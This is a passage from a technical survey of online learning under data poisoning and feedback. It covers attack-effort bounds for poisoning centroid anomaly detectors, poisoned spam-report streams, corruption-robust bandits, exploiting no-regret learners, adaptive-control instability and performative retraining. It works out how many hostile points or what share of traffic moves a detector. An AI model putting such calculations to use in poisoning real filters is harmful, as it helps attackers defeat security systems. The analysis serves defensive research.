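The best attack places each point at distance r from the centre, in the direction of the exploit. At a constant learning rate γ, each accepted point moves the centre by γr, so moving it a distance D takes D/(γr) points. If the program instead gives its n past points and all new points equal weight, each new point moves the centre less than the one before. After k hostile points the centre has moved by about r × ln(1 + k/n), so the attacker needs about n(e^(D/r) − 1) points to move it a distance D.

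The table compares the two for n = 1,000 and γ = 0.001, which give a new point the same weight at the start.

| Distance to move the centre (D) | Hostile points at constant γ | Hostile points when the program keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.179r | 179 | 196 |
| r | 1,000 | 1,718 |
| 3r | 3,000 | 19,086 |
| 10r | 10,000 | about 22 million |

These figures agree with the published theorems. Nelson and Joseph showed in 2006 that the attacker's effort grows exponentially with distance when the program keeps every point. Kloft and Laskov proved the same bound in a different way, and also proved that the effort is only proportional to distance when the program has a fixed memory of n points. Their simplest fixed-memory rule is the running example with γ = 1/n.

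Other ways of forgetting do no better. Kloft and Laskov considered removing the oldest point, a random point, or the point nearest to the new one. In simulations of nearest-point removal, the attack still advanced in proportion to the number of hostile points, even though this rule preserves variety in the remaining data. When the data had many dimensions, the attack advanced faster than against the simplest rule.

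The exponential protection matters much less for targets close to the limit. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010), an earlier version of the work, measured 20 real exploits against recorded web traffic and found that the centre had to move by only 0.058 to 0.179 radii. At those distances, keeping every past point raises the number of points an attacker must send by less than 10%. In a test with the nearest-point rule and 250 initial training points, attackers succeeded after sending at most 35% of that number.

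Keeping every observation also prevents the program from following honest change. After the 19,086 hostile points in the table, a new observation has a weight of about 1/20,000, and the weight would be just as small after 19,086 honest points. The distance limit makes the program reject all new traffic if normal traffic suddenly moves by 3r, so it never learns the change at any γ. It still accepts points from an attacker who covers the same distance in small steps.

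### An attacker with a limited share of the data

So far the attacker has supplied every input. Suppose they supply only a share s, and honest inputs keep arriving around the original centre. When the centre has moved by D, each hostile point pushes it forward by γr and each honest point pulls it back by γD on average. The forces balance when sr = (1 − s)D, so the centre stops at

D = r × s/(1 − s)

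The learning rate cancels out. The analysis is the same as for the lasting attacker, except that the distance limit now restricts B to r plus the distance the centre has already moved. An attacker who controls 5% of the data can move the centre by at most 0.053r on average. The limit rises to 0.25r with 20% of the data and to r with half. To move the centre by 3r, the attacker must control three-quarters of all inputs.

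Kloft and Laskov prove this limit for the average position of the centre. The attack fails when the required distance is larger than the limit. One sentence in their paper reverses this condition, but their later formula implies the correct one. If the program keeps all past data, the centre approaches the same limit more slowly. With s = 5% and n = 1,000, the centre covers 90% of the possible distance after about 2,400 inputs at a constant rate of 1/n, and after about 10,300 if the program keeps everything.

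For the 20 exploits, the formula gives critical shares between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. In Kloft and Laskov's simulation, an attack using an exploit with a critical share of 15.2% failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%. An attacker might struggle to supply even 5% of the traffic to a busy public website but could easily supply that much to a quiet one.

The formula assumes that the program accepts every honest input. As the centre moves, the program rejects some honest inputs, which weakens the pull back towards the truth and speeds up the attack. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard that restores a safe earlier state and pauses updates if the program rejects more than a fraction α of honest inputs. The formula then gives a limit of r × (s + α(1 − s))/((1 − s)(1 − α)). For s = 5% and α = 0.5%, this is 0.058r, only slightly above the original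 0.053r.

To measure α, the operator has to know which requests are honest. The experiment used a separate set of 500 clean requests for this. Kloft and Laskov suggest collecting new data for a period such as 24 hours, and training on it only once the operator has a reliable estimate of the false alarm rate. But honest drift also raises the false alarm rate, because genuine new traffic looks abnormal to an old model. The safeguard would then restore an outdated state.

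### Why drift and poisoning can look the same

The parcel example began with two identical streams, one from a genuine change and one from false reports. The argument that no update rule can handle both has four premises:

1. The rule sees only the stream of inputs, so identical streams produce the same estimate (or the same spread of estimates, if the rule uses random numbers).
2. The true value can change honestly from a to b and produce a certain stream.
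3. An attacker can produce the same stream while the true value stays at a.
4. To handle both cases, the rule must end up near b after the honest change and near a after the attack.

The estimate e is the same in both cases, so its distances from a and b add up to at least the distance between a and b. If a = 60% and b = 20%, that distance is 40 points, so the error must be at least 20 points in one of the cases. An estimate of 40% is off by 20 points in both, which is the smallest possible worst-case error. This limit applies to every learning rate, memory length and drift detector, because they all work from the stream.

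Premise 2 can fail if the operator knows how fast the world can change. A program tracking outdoor temperature can safely ignore a jump of 40 degrees in a minute, but there is no comparable physical limit on how fast spam can change.

Premise 3 depends on what share of the reports the attacker controls. A spammer who can add reports but can't remove honest ones must submit two-thirds of all reports to make a true share of 60% look like 20%, but only 5% to make it look like 57%. A small attacker can therefore imitate gradual drift but not a large jump.

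Operators have most control over premise 1, because they can give the system information from outside the stream.

### Trusted labels, limits per source and bounds on the corrupted share

Suppose the operator pays staff to label a random sample of recent parcel emails. The attacker can't influence these labels, so the operator can use them to tell a real change from a false one. The number needed depends on the size of the suspected change. About 24 labels give a standard error of 10 points, a quarter of the 40-point gap between 60% and 20%. The operator needs about 4,300 for the same precision relative to a three-point gap. Using trusted labels is therefore cheap against a large false shift but expensive against a small lasting bias. The labels also have to be recent, since those from before the suspected change can't show whether it was real.

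Limiting how much each source can contribute, as Bursztein recommended for Gmail, means an attacker needs more accounts, not just more reports. If every account has one vote and 1,000 honest accounts report, a spammer needs 53 accounts to get 5% of the votes, however many reports each account files. This works if accounts are costly to create or acquire, but not if the attacker can open thousands for free. It also discards information from honest users who report often.

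An operator who knows a bound on the corrupted share can limit the error without identifying the attacker. If the reports show a spam share p and at most a share s of them are false, the true share lies between (p − s)/(1 − s) and p/(1 − s). For p = 57% and s = 5%, the range is 54.7% to 60%. Its width is s/(1 − s), the same ratio that limited the attack on the centre. More data reduces sampling noise but doesn't narrow this range.

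Limiting the share of corrupted data is not always enough when the patterns to be learned are more complicated. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) studies learners that estimate an entire probability distribution from samples. It compares an attacker who fixes a corrupting distribution in advance with one who sees the honest samples before adding their own. Earlier work had shown that any class of distributions that can be learned from clean samples can also be learned when the first attacker adds data, with an error proportional to the corrupted share. The paper gives a class for which this fails against the second attacker, so that no constant multiple of the corrupted share bounds the learner's error, however much data it has.

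The proof generalises the two-stream argument by showing that, after tampering, nobody can reliably tell whether samples came from one true distribution or from a random choice among many others, all far from the first. Lechner and colleagues describe the learning problem as somewhat contrived, and it needs an unlimited range of possible values. For a finite range, a remedy from earlier work is to collect a larger dataset and train on a random part of it. The result therefore doesn't affect a filter that estimates one percentage, but it shows that a bound proved for a simple quantity need not hold for a complex model.

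Guarantees are easier to prove when the attacker's share of the training data shrinks toward zero. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, considered an attacker who knows which case the system will have to judge and changes training data to make it fail on that case. Learning remains possible if the number of changed examples grows more slowly than the dataset. A single burst of changes meets this condition if the system keeps all its data. An attacker who continually changes a constant share of the data violates it, and so does any burst against a system that keeps only recent data, because the burst can make up most of the data the system still holds.

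### Continual learning under poisoning

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) extends these questions to models that train on a sequence of datasets, or tasks. The models it studies limit forgetting by penalizing movement away from the previous weights. With one weight, a penalty of strength H gives the running example's update with γ = 1/(1 + H).

One way to classify attacks is by how many of the T tasks the attacker poisons, how large each change is, and whether the changes push in a consistent direction.

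| Tasks poisoned | Size of each change | Direction | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Bounded | Consistent | None |
| A constant share | Grows with T | Any | None |
| A fixed number, K | Grows with T | Any | Error falls in proportion to K²/T |
| A constant share | Bounded | Averages to zero | Error falls in proportion to 1/T in a special case |

The proof for the first row uses one weight and an attacker who shifts every task by the same amount Δ. After T updates the average error is

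Δ + (1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)…(1 − γ_T) × (starting error − Δ)

If the product shrinks to zero, the model loses its starting error but ends up wrong by Δ, and if the product stays above zero, part of the starting error remains even without an attack. The model therefore can't learn from the data without also absorbing the shift. Hu and Duan attribute this to poisoning becoming statistically indistinguishable from honest change, but the true weight in their proof never changes. The two-stream argument supplies the missing step and also covers rules that choose γ after looking at the data.

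In the second row, averaging T tasks divides the noise variance by T, so adding tasks doesn't help if the attacker's variance grows at least as fast as T.

For the third row, Hu and Duan propose a check on each pair of neighbouring tasks. A large update alone doesn't show an attack, because it could come from a poisoned task or from a clean one that corrects earlier damage. Their method combines the last two updates to cancel the influence of everything before them. If the resulting score is far above its recent average, the system discards both updates and returns to the earlier weights. In their tests on image classifiers, the method caught all ten poisoned tasks out of 100.

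The guarantee assumes that the attacker changes only labels and that all tasks share the same true weights, which rules out honest drift. A real abrupt shift would raise the score as an attack does, and the system would lose two tasks of data. Afterwards, neighbouring tasks would agree again and the system would learn the new pattern. A false shift that continues unchanged should likewise trigger the alarm when it begins and then pass as normal. The check therefore suits occasional attacks, but the operator still needs outside information to guard against a lasting one.

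### Corruption-robust bandits

Recommendation systems often learn from partial feedback. For example, a news site that shows one of several headlines records clicks only for that headline. Researchers call this a bandit problem. The usual algorithms for it quickly stop showing options that look poor. Over a million rounds, they try a clearly inferior option a number of times proportional to the logarithm of a million, which is about 14. An attacker who corrupts the feedback from a similarly small number of early trials can make the best option look inferior, and the algorithm then rarely tries it again.

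*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) measures an attack by C, the sum over all rounds of the largest change the attacker made to any option's reward. Its algorithm runs several learners at different speeds. The fastest receives data from about half the rounds, the next from a quarter, and so on. If 1,000 rounds are corrupted, a learner that receives one round in 1,000 will get one corrupted round on average. When a slow learner rules out an option, all the faster ones must drop it too. The system therefore learns quickly from clean data, and the slow learners correct the fast ones when the data is corrupted.

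The algorithm's regret grows in proportion to C, the total amount of corruption, and the operator doesn't need to know C in advance. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) improves the bound so that corruption adds to the normal regret instead of multiplying it, using an algorithm that never permanently rules out an option.

These results give strong protection against bursts. If an attacker corrupts 1,000 rounds out of a million, C is at most 1,000 (for rewards between 0 and 1), and the extra loss per round is small. If the attacker corrupts 5% of rounds indefinitely, C can reach 50,000 over the same million rounds and grows as long as the system runs, so the average loss may not fall. Both papers also assume that the true rewards stay the same on average. A site whose readers' interests change would need to stop relying on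 old data, and would lose some of the slow learners' protection as a result.

### What a regret bound leaves out

Regret compares the learner's losses with a benchmark's on the data that arrived. If an attacker tampered with that data, low regret means only that the learner did nearly as well as the benchmark on false data. This limit also applies to the regret bounds that hold for any sequence of losses, seemingly including sequences an attacker chooses.

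Suppose the false reports in the parcel example continue, and the reported spam share stays at 20% while the true share is 60%. The learner settles at 20%. This is also the best fixed estimate for the reported data, so the learner's average regret on that data falls to zero. On the true data, its squared error is 1,600 a day higher than that of a fixed estimate of 60%.

Let C be the total amount by which tampering can change the loss of any one setting. The learner's true loss is at most C above its reported loss, and the benchmark's reported loss is at most C above its true loss. The true regret is therefore at most the reported regret plus 2C. A small burst of tampering weakens the original guarantee only slightly, but a lasting attack increases C in every round.

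Regret has another limitation even when all the data is genuine. The benchmark's score assumes the inputs would have been the same if the learner had acted differently, but a strategic user would have sent different inputs.

### Exploiting a learner with no regret

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2018) studies a seller who repeatedly offers an item to a buyer. The buyer's value for the item varies at random, and the buyer chooses bids with a learning algorithm whose average regret falls to zero. Many standard algorithms of this type are mean-based, meaning they rarely choose an action whose total past reward is well below the best. Against a mean-based buyer, the seller can design a changing series of auctions that captures almost all of the items' value. The buyer gains almost nothing, even though its average regret still falls to zero. The paper also constructs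 a different no-regret algorithm against which the seller can do no better than charge the best fixed price.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extended the analysis to general games. In an example that uses the same idea, a spam filter has three settings and a sender can use either of two message styles.

| Filter setting | Filter's gain, style 1 | Filter's gain, style 2 | Sender's gain, style 1 | Sender's gain, style 2 |
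|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

If the sender commits to any fixed mix of styles and the filter responds with its best setting, the sender's average gain is at most zero. Setting C is the filter's best response only if the sender uses style 1 at least half the time, and the losses from style 1 then cancel the gains from style 2.

The sender does much better by changing styles over time. Suppose the filter always uses the setting with the highest total so far, and the sender uses style 1 for 500 rounds and then style 2 for 500. After the first half, the totals are 50 for A, −500 for B and 0 for C. In the second half, A loses its lead after about 50 rounds. B is now the best setting, but it needs all 500 rounds to recover from its earlier losses, so the filter uses C for the last 450 rounds. The sender gains about 900 in total.

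The filter and the best fixed setting both total about zero, so the filter has no regret. The sender succeeded because the filter counted too many past rounds. If it counted only the last 100, it would use C for about 40 rounds before switching to B. A shorter memory defeats this plan, although a sender who knew the memory length could look for another.

Swap regret is a stricter standard that detects the failure. For each action, it measures how much better the learner would have done by using a single replacement in all the rounds where it used that action. In the example, replacing C with B would have gained 450, so a learner with low swap regret would have had to switch to B much earlier.

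Deng and colleagues proved that an opponent facing a learner with low swap regret can earn no more per round than it would by committing in advance to the best fixed strategy, apart from a difference that vanishes over time. In the rounds where such a learner uses a given action, that action is close to the best response to the opponent's average behaviour in those rounds, so the opponent could have earned about as much by committing to that average behaviour. They also showed that an opponent can earn nearly as much as the best commitment would against any no-regret learner, and in some games much more against a mean-based one.

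Low swap regret limits what an opponent gains from timing, but it doesn't help when the data is false, because the learner calculates swap regret from that same data.

### Who leads and who follows

These are Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a plan and a follower responds. Research on strategic classification, where people change their behaviour to get a better result from a classifier, usually treats the system as the leader. For example, a bank publishes a lending rule, and applicants then adjust their finances to satisfy it.

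Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that relative update frequency decides who leads. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers have time to find the emails that best evade it, so the filter leads. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, each new batch of spam will mostly face a filter that has already adapted to it. A sensible spammer then plans for the filter's response, so the spammers lead. They prove that when one side updates sufficiently faster and both learn in suitable ways, the system and its users settle into the equilibrium in which the slower side leads.

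Both sides can gain when the operator follows, even though the operator might expect to lose. In this small example, each cell gives the filter operator's gain first and that of a group of bulk senders second.

| | Plain emails | Disguised emails |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient filter | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Strict filter | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the filter leads, the senders disguise their emails, because disguise gets them 4 instead of 3 against a lenient filter and 1 instead of 0 against a strict one. The operator's best choice is then the strict filter, and each side gets 1. If the senders lead, disguise no longer benefits them, because they know the filter will quickly become strict if they disguise their emails and lenient if they don't. They send plain emails, and each side gets 3.

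Zrnic and colleagues show that, in a standard learning problem too, both the system and its users do better when the users lead. The system uses logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of a person's features into a probability, and users try to raise the probability they receive.

In other settings, changing who leads can leave one side worse off. Zrnic and colleagues cite reports that ride-sharing drivers sometimes log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to react to the apparent shortage, and return when fares have risen. The drivers lead because the algorithm reacts so quickly, and passengers pay higher fares as a result.

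The operator also needs to know how quickly users adapt before choosing whether to update faster or slower than they do. Zrnic and colleagues suggest estimating this from how fast the incoming data shifts. Their result for logistic regression assumes users can change their features but not the true labels, so it applies to spammers who reword their messages but not to those who file false reports.

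## Stability when updates change the incoming data

Updates can make a system worse even when no one has manipulated its data. If feedback arrives late, the system may correct an error it has already fixed. If its outputs change the data, it may learn from an error it caused. Slower updating prevents some of these failures but only delays others.

### Late feedback

Suppose each update in the running example uses an error that is d updates old. With a constant true value and no noise, the gap between the estimate and the true value follows this rule:

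new gap = current gap − γ × (gap d updates ago)

The gap shrinks to zero only if the learning rate γ is below 2 sin(π/(2(2d + 1))).

| Delay in updates (d) | Stable below this γ | Highest γ with no overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.0037 |

With a delay of one update, γ = 1 and a gap of 40 points, the first update closes the gap completely. The second still uses the old gap of 40, so it overshoots by 40 points. The gap then runs 40, 0, −40, −40, 0, 40, 40 and repeats every six updates. At a higher rate each swing is larger than the last, and at a lower rate the swings die out. In general, swings of constant size repeat every 4d + 2 updates, and substituting a swing with that period into the update rule gives the limit above.

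If a system updates once per labelled email and receives 1,000 a day, labels that arrive a week late are 7,000 updates old, so γ must stay below about 0.0002.

A spam filter that estimates a single percentage can avoid this limit by comparing each late label with its current estimate instead of the old one. Any γ below 2 is then stable, and the delay only makes the estimate out of date. Many systems can't do this because they observe only the results of their earlier outputs. For example, an autopilot can measure how far an aircraft tilted, but not how far it would have tilted under the current settings.

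### Controllers that tune themselves

Control engineers have worked on this problem since the 1950s. A controller sends commands to a machine, which engineers call the plant, and measures the result. An autopilot, for example, moves an aircraft's control surfaces. The same movement has different effects at different speeds and altitudes, so one fixed setting may not suit the whole flight. An adaptive controller changes its own settings, or parameters, during use.

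The usual design includes a reference model, which is a formula for how the plant should respond. The tracking error e is the difference between the actual response and the model's. The earliest widely known method is the MIT rule, which Whitaker and colleagues developed in 1958. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, give it as

rate of change of θ = −k × e × (slope of e with respect to θ)

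where θ is the parameter and k sets the update speed. This is gradient descent on the squared tracking error, so it resembles the methods that train neural networks.

The MIT rule can become unstable when there is enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter, for the same reason as in the delay example. For a plant with a second-order response, where the output takes time to build up speed as well as to move, the highest stable k is also inversely proportional to the square of a constant command. Doubling the command cuts the limit to a quarter, so a controller that works in gentle manoeuvres can fail in a sharp one.

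### What a Lyapunov proof guarantees

In the 1960s and 1970s, engineers replaced the MIT rule with update rules that they could prove stable. The proofs use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero when all errors are zero, is positive otherwise, and never increases as the system runs. It works like the energy of a pendulum with friction, which never rises, so the pendulum can't swing higher than where it was released.

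Annaswamy (2023), in *Lessons from Adaptive Control*, gives a simple example. The plant's output is φθ, where φ is a known signal and θ is an unknown constant. The system's guess is wrong by θ̃, so its prediction is wrong by e = φθ̃. It changes the guess at a rate of −ηeφ. The Lyapunov function V = θ̃² then changes at the rate

2θ̃ × (−ηeφ) = −2ηe²

which is never positive. The guess therefore never gets worse, and the proof sets no upper limit on the update speed η, because the correction changes continuously with the error. In the running example, each update multiplies the squared gap by (1 − γ)², which is below one only if γ is between 0 and 2.

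Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues (2011), in *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems*, work through a case with feedback. The plant's state x follows

rate of change of x = −ax + b(u + θx)

where u is the command, a and b are known positive numbers, and θ is unknown. The controller subtracts its estimate of θx from the command. It changes the estimate at a rate of −Γxe, where e is now the model's state minus the plant's, and the adaptation gain Γ sets the update speed. The Lyapunov function is

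V = e²/2 + bθ̃²/(2Γ)

Tracking errors and parameter errors affect each other through a term bθ̃xe. The update rule adds the same term with the opposite sign, so the two cancel and V changes at a rate of −ae². A further argument shows that the tracking error goes to zero. The proof again holds for any positive Γ.

The parameter error does not have to go to zero, which Annaswamy describes as good performance with imperfect learning. The controller only has to find parameters that work for the commands it has received so far, and those parameters may fail under a different command.

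The cancellation also requires the plant to have exactly the assumed form, with known signals and unknown weights. Different stability arguments are needed for controllers that learn which signals to use as well as how to weight them.

### The counterexample of Rohrs and colleagues

Models of real machines always omit some fast behaviour, such as bending in an aircraft's frame. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) showed in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that a small omission can make a provably stable controller fail.

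Their controller assumes a plant with the transfer function 2/(s + 1). A transfer function describes how a plant responds to inputs at different frequencies, and this one describes a plant that settles at twice its input over a few seconds. The real plant multiplies this by

229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The extra factor describes a disturbance that dies out about 15 times as fast as the main response. It barely affects the response to slow commands, so an engineer could easily leave it out.

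The controller computes u = k_y × (measured output) + k_r × (command) and adapts both parameters. The assumed plant would match the reference model, 3/(s + 3), at k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5. If the command is constant, however, any pair that sums to 0.5 gives the correct output, so k_y = −17 and k_r = 17.5 would look just as good.

In the assumed plant, making k_y more negative only speeds up the response, however negative it gets. In the real plant, the standard stability test gives a limit of k_y ≈ −17.03. Beyond that limit, the loop oscillates at about 16.1 radians per second (2.6 cycles per second), and the oscillation grows. The limit doesn't appear in the Lyapunov proof because it comes from the factor that the model leaves out.

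Rohrs and colleagues started from k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.14, set the adaptation gains to one, and simulated several combinations of commands and measurement disturbances.

| Command | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin(16.1t) | None | Growing oscillation, then instability |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin(8t) | None | No instability observed |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin(16.1t) | Growing oscillation, then instability |
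| 2.0 | 0.5 sin(8t) | Output looks steady, k_y drifts, then instability |
| 0 | 3.0 (constant) | Output looks steady, k_y drifts, then instability |

The growing oscillations are a form of overshoot. At 16.1 radians per second, the response lags by half a cycle (180 degrees), so each correction arrives after the error has reversed and makes it larger. At 8 radians per second, the lag is only 133 degrees, and corrections do not amplify the error in this way.

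The drift instead comes from the update for k_y, which multiplies the tracking error by the measured output. A disturbance in the measurement appears in both, so their product contains the disturbance squared. The square of a sine wave has a positive average, so a sinusoidal disturbance keeps moving k_y in one direction. The output can look steady throughout because k_r moves to compensate. Rohrs and colleagues report that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the remaining disturbance. Halving the disturbance therefore makes the system take four times as long to become unstable, but doesn't prevent instability if the disturbance lasts. Reducing the adaptation gain should likewise slow the drift without stopping it.

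Some systems repeatedly fail and recover, a pattern engineers call bursting. While the command is constant, small disturbances move the parameters along the line of equally good pairs until the loop starts to oscillate. The oscillation gives the controller more varied data, which moves the parameters back to safe values. The output then settles, and the drift begins again. An operator who checks only the tracking error sees long quiet periods and sudden, apparently unexplained failures.

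In *Adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, Rohrs (1982) concluded that engineers could not confidently use any of the existing algorithms he examined. He proved that the adaptation step can turn a bounded error into an unbounded parameter change. His argument that this can destabilize the whole loop relies on partly heuristic arguments and simulations. Hovakimyan and colleagues call the explanation incomplete, but agree that the algorithms of the time could not limit how fast the closed loop reacted.

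### The 1967 X-15 crash

On 15 November 1967, an X-15 rocket plane with an adaptive controller crashed and killed its pilot, Michael Adams. In lecture slides, Hovakimyan attributes the crash to a controller that was stable but not robust.

In the usual account of the accident, the controller played a smaller role. An electrical disturbance, a drift off heading and a spin came before the final failure. The plane left the spin in a dive, and the controller, whose gain was still too high, kept it oscillating in pitch until it broke up. The controller therefore helped prevent a recovery but was not the only cause. The crash also doesn't test the counterexample directly, because the controller used a different method, which raised the gain until it detected a slight oscillation and then lowered it. Hovakimyan and colleagues use the crash to support a more modest point, that engineers of the period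 went from idea to flight test with very little analysis.

### Repairs and their costs

Engineers developed several repairs, mostly in the 1980s. Each one requires some extra knowledge about the plant, or gives up some speed or accuracy.

**Persistent excitation** means varying the commands enough that every parameter error affects the output. In the example above, a varying command would distinguish k_y = −1 from k_y = −17. The parameters then converge, and a small disturbance causes only a limited error. But the variation disturbs the plant, and Hovakimyan and colleagues point out that nobody can verify in advance that a command will vary enough. The command must also stay at frequencies where the model is accurate, since a command at 16.1 radians per second caused the first failure in the table. Alexander Feldbaum argued in 1960 that a controller must both probe the plant to learn about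 it and act cautiously enough to keep it stable.

A dead zone stops updates when the error is smaller than a set threshold. It prevents drift if the threshold is larger than any error the disturbance can cause, but the drift returns if the engineer underestimates the disturbance. The system also never corrects errors below the threshold. In the parcel example, a dead zone of five points could leave the estimate five points wrong forever.

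Parameter leakage continually pulls each parameter back towards a chosen value. In the running example, leakage towards zero changes the update to

new estimate = old estimate + γ × (observation − old estimate) − γσ × old estimate

where σ is the strength of the leak. For a true value of 60% and σ = 0.05, the estimate settles at 60/1.05, or 57.1%. The leak therefore causes an error of 2.9 points even without any disturbance. Pulling towards 50% instead would reduce this error to about half a point, but the engineer has to know in advance that 50% is a good guess. A variant called e-modification makes the leak proportional to the size of the tracking error, so it weakens as tracking improves. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare such changes to regularization in machine learning, which penalizes large weights.

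Normalisation scales down updates when the input signal is large. Suppose an output is φθ and each update changes the estimate of θ by −γφe, where e is the predicted output minus the actual output. Each update then multiplies the parameter error by 1 − γφ². At γ = 0.1 and φ = 10, this factor is −9, so the error grows ninefold at every update. Dividing the update by 1 + φ² changes the factor to about 0.90. However, the normalised rule learns half as fast at φ = 1. Normalisation limits overshoot but doesn't remove the steady push that makes the estimate drift.

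Projection keeps the parameters within fixed limits. In the counterexample, a limit of −10 on k_y would keep the parameter well short of −17. For some linear plants whose full state the controller can measure, projection also provably lets the system tolerate some time delay. But the engineer must know a safe range in advance, and the system can never reach the best value if it lies outside that range. The parameters can also still drift up to their limits, so performance can still get worse.

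### The dispute over L1 adaptive control

None of these repairs determines how fast a controller can safely adapt. Hovakimyan and colleagues describe flight tests in the late 1990s for which the US Air Force and Boeing ran many simulations to choose an adaptation rate for each flight condition. Fast adaptation caused rapid changes in the control signals and made the aircraft more sensitive to time delays.

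L1 adaptive control is meant to remove this conflict. *Stability Margins of L1 Adaptive Controller* (Cao and Hovakimyan, 2006) presents it as a way to adapt quickly while keeping a proven margin for delays and for errors in the plant's gain. The controller runs a model of the plant, called a predictor, and adapts its parameters to reduce the difference between the predictor and the real plant. It then passes the command through a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and weakens fast ones.

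In the simple case above, the prediction error is at most 2θ_max/√Γ, where θ_max is a known limit on the size of the unknown parameter. Raising the adaptation gain Γ a hundredfold cuts this bound to a tenth. Hovakimyan and colleagues conclude that hardware is the only limit on how fast the estimate can adapt, while the filter determines robustness. They also note that a small prediction error does not guarantee stability, because the plant and the predictor could diverge together.

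A simple filter with a bandwidth of 2 radians per second weakens the dangerous oscillation in the counterexample, reducing a signal at 16.1 radians per second to 12% of its size. But it also delays that signal by another 83 degrees, and it delays a useful signal at 1 radian per second by 27 degrees.

Ioannou, Annaswamy and colleagues (2014), in *L1-Adaptive Control*, found that, for a simple plant, adding L1's filter to the standard adaptive controller worsened the bounds on both performance and robustness. They also argue that very high adaptation gains can cause numerical instability and make the system less robust to fast dynamics omitted from the model. Several of these critics had helped develop the standard methods that L1 was meant to improve on.

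In *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control*, Ortega and Panteley (2014) show that, for the designs they study, the stabilising part is equivalent to a proportional-integral (PI) controller, a standard fixed rule that responds to the current error and the sum of past errors. Adaptation only adds a disturbance, which dies out if the system stays bounded. Faster adaptation makes the system approach the PI controller sooner. In their view, the established way to separate adaptation from control is to use a small gain, so that the parameters change slowly compared with the system being controlled.

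Hovakimyan's group published rebuttals in which it calls the critics' theoretical claims wrong. In *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control*, the group accepts that, for a known linear plant with an unknown disturbance, an engineer can derive the L1 structure from a PI controller, but only if the integral uses the prediction error and the command passes through a filter. Raising the integral gain reduces robustness in an ordinary PI controller, but the group says the gain in the L1 version can be as high as the processor allows. In *Comparison of architectures and robustness of model reference adaptive controllers*, Kharisov, Hovakimyan and Åström (2014) concede that "adaptive" may be the wrong word when the controller adapts only to a disturbance, because the closed loop is then linear.

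The same Q&A reports that an L1 controller used one set of parameters to fly a small-scale NASA transport aircraft safely as it slowed from 80 to 40 knots. This shows that the design can work on a real aircraft, but showing that the adaptation was necessary would require flying a well-tuned fixed controller under the same conditions.

Even if L1's supporters are right, the filter limits how quickly changes in the controller's estimate reach the aircraft. Hovakimyan and colleagues state that the controller cannot compensate for anything outside the filter's bandwidth. L1 therefore limits the speed of the output rather than the speed of learning, and choosing the right filter remains an open problem.

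### Retraining on data that reacts to the model

A prediction can change what it predicts. A strict spam filter leads spammers to send other kinds of messages, and a coding assistant that trains on its users' reactions affects the reactions it will receive. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces this idea to work on economic forecasting from 1928. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of it in 2020 under the name performative prediction.

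They studied repeated retraining, in which an operator deploys a model, collects the data that results, fits a new model to that data alone, and deploys it. A model is performatively stable if this procedure leaves it unchanged. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) summarises the theorem, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under these conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex in the model's weights, with a minimum curvature of μ.
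- The loss is smooth, so its slope changes by at most β times the change in the weights or the data.
- The data is ε-sensitive, meaning that moving the weights by some distance moves the distribution of the data by at most ε times that distance.
- The ratio εβ/μ is below one.

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/μ. If the ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance by a factor of about a thousand. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that retraining can diverge if any one of the assumptions fails. The theorem, like the tracking bounds, requires strong convexity, so it doesn't cover most neural networks.

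### A worked example with one number

Suppose the mean of the data after deploying an estimate θ is m + aθ, where a measures how strongly the data reacts. The running example's update, without noise, becomes

new θ = θ + γ × (m + aθ − θ)

The stable estimate is m/(1 − a), and each update multiplies the current estimate's distance from it by 1 − γ(1 − a). Setting γ = 1 fits each new model only to the latest data.

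| Reaction (a) | Factor at γ = 1 | Factor at γ = 0.4 | Factor at γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

If a = −1.5, spammers abandon parcel emails as the filter's estimate θ rises, and the spam share is 100 − 1.5θ percent. The stable estimate is 40%, which produces a spam share of 40%. Starting from 44%, full retraining gives estimates of 34%, 49%, 26.5% and 60.25%, and eventually alternates between 0% and 100%. If each update instead moves the estimate a fraction γ of the way to the current spam share, the estimate converges for any γ between 0 and 0.8. With γ = 0.4, it reaches 40% in one update.

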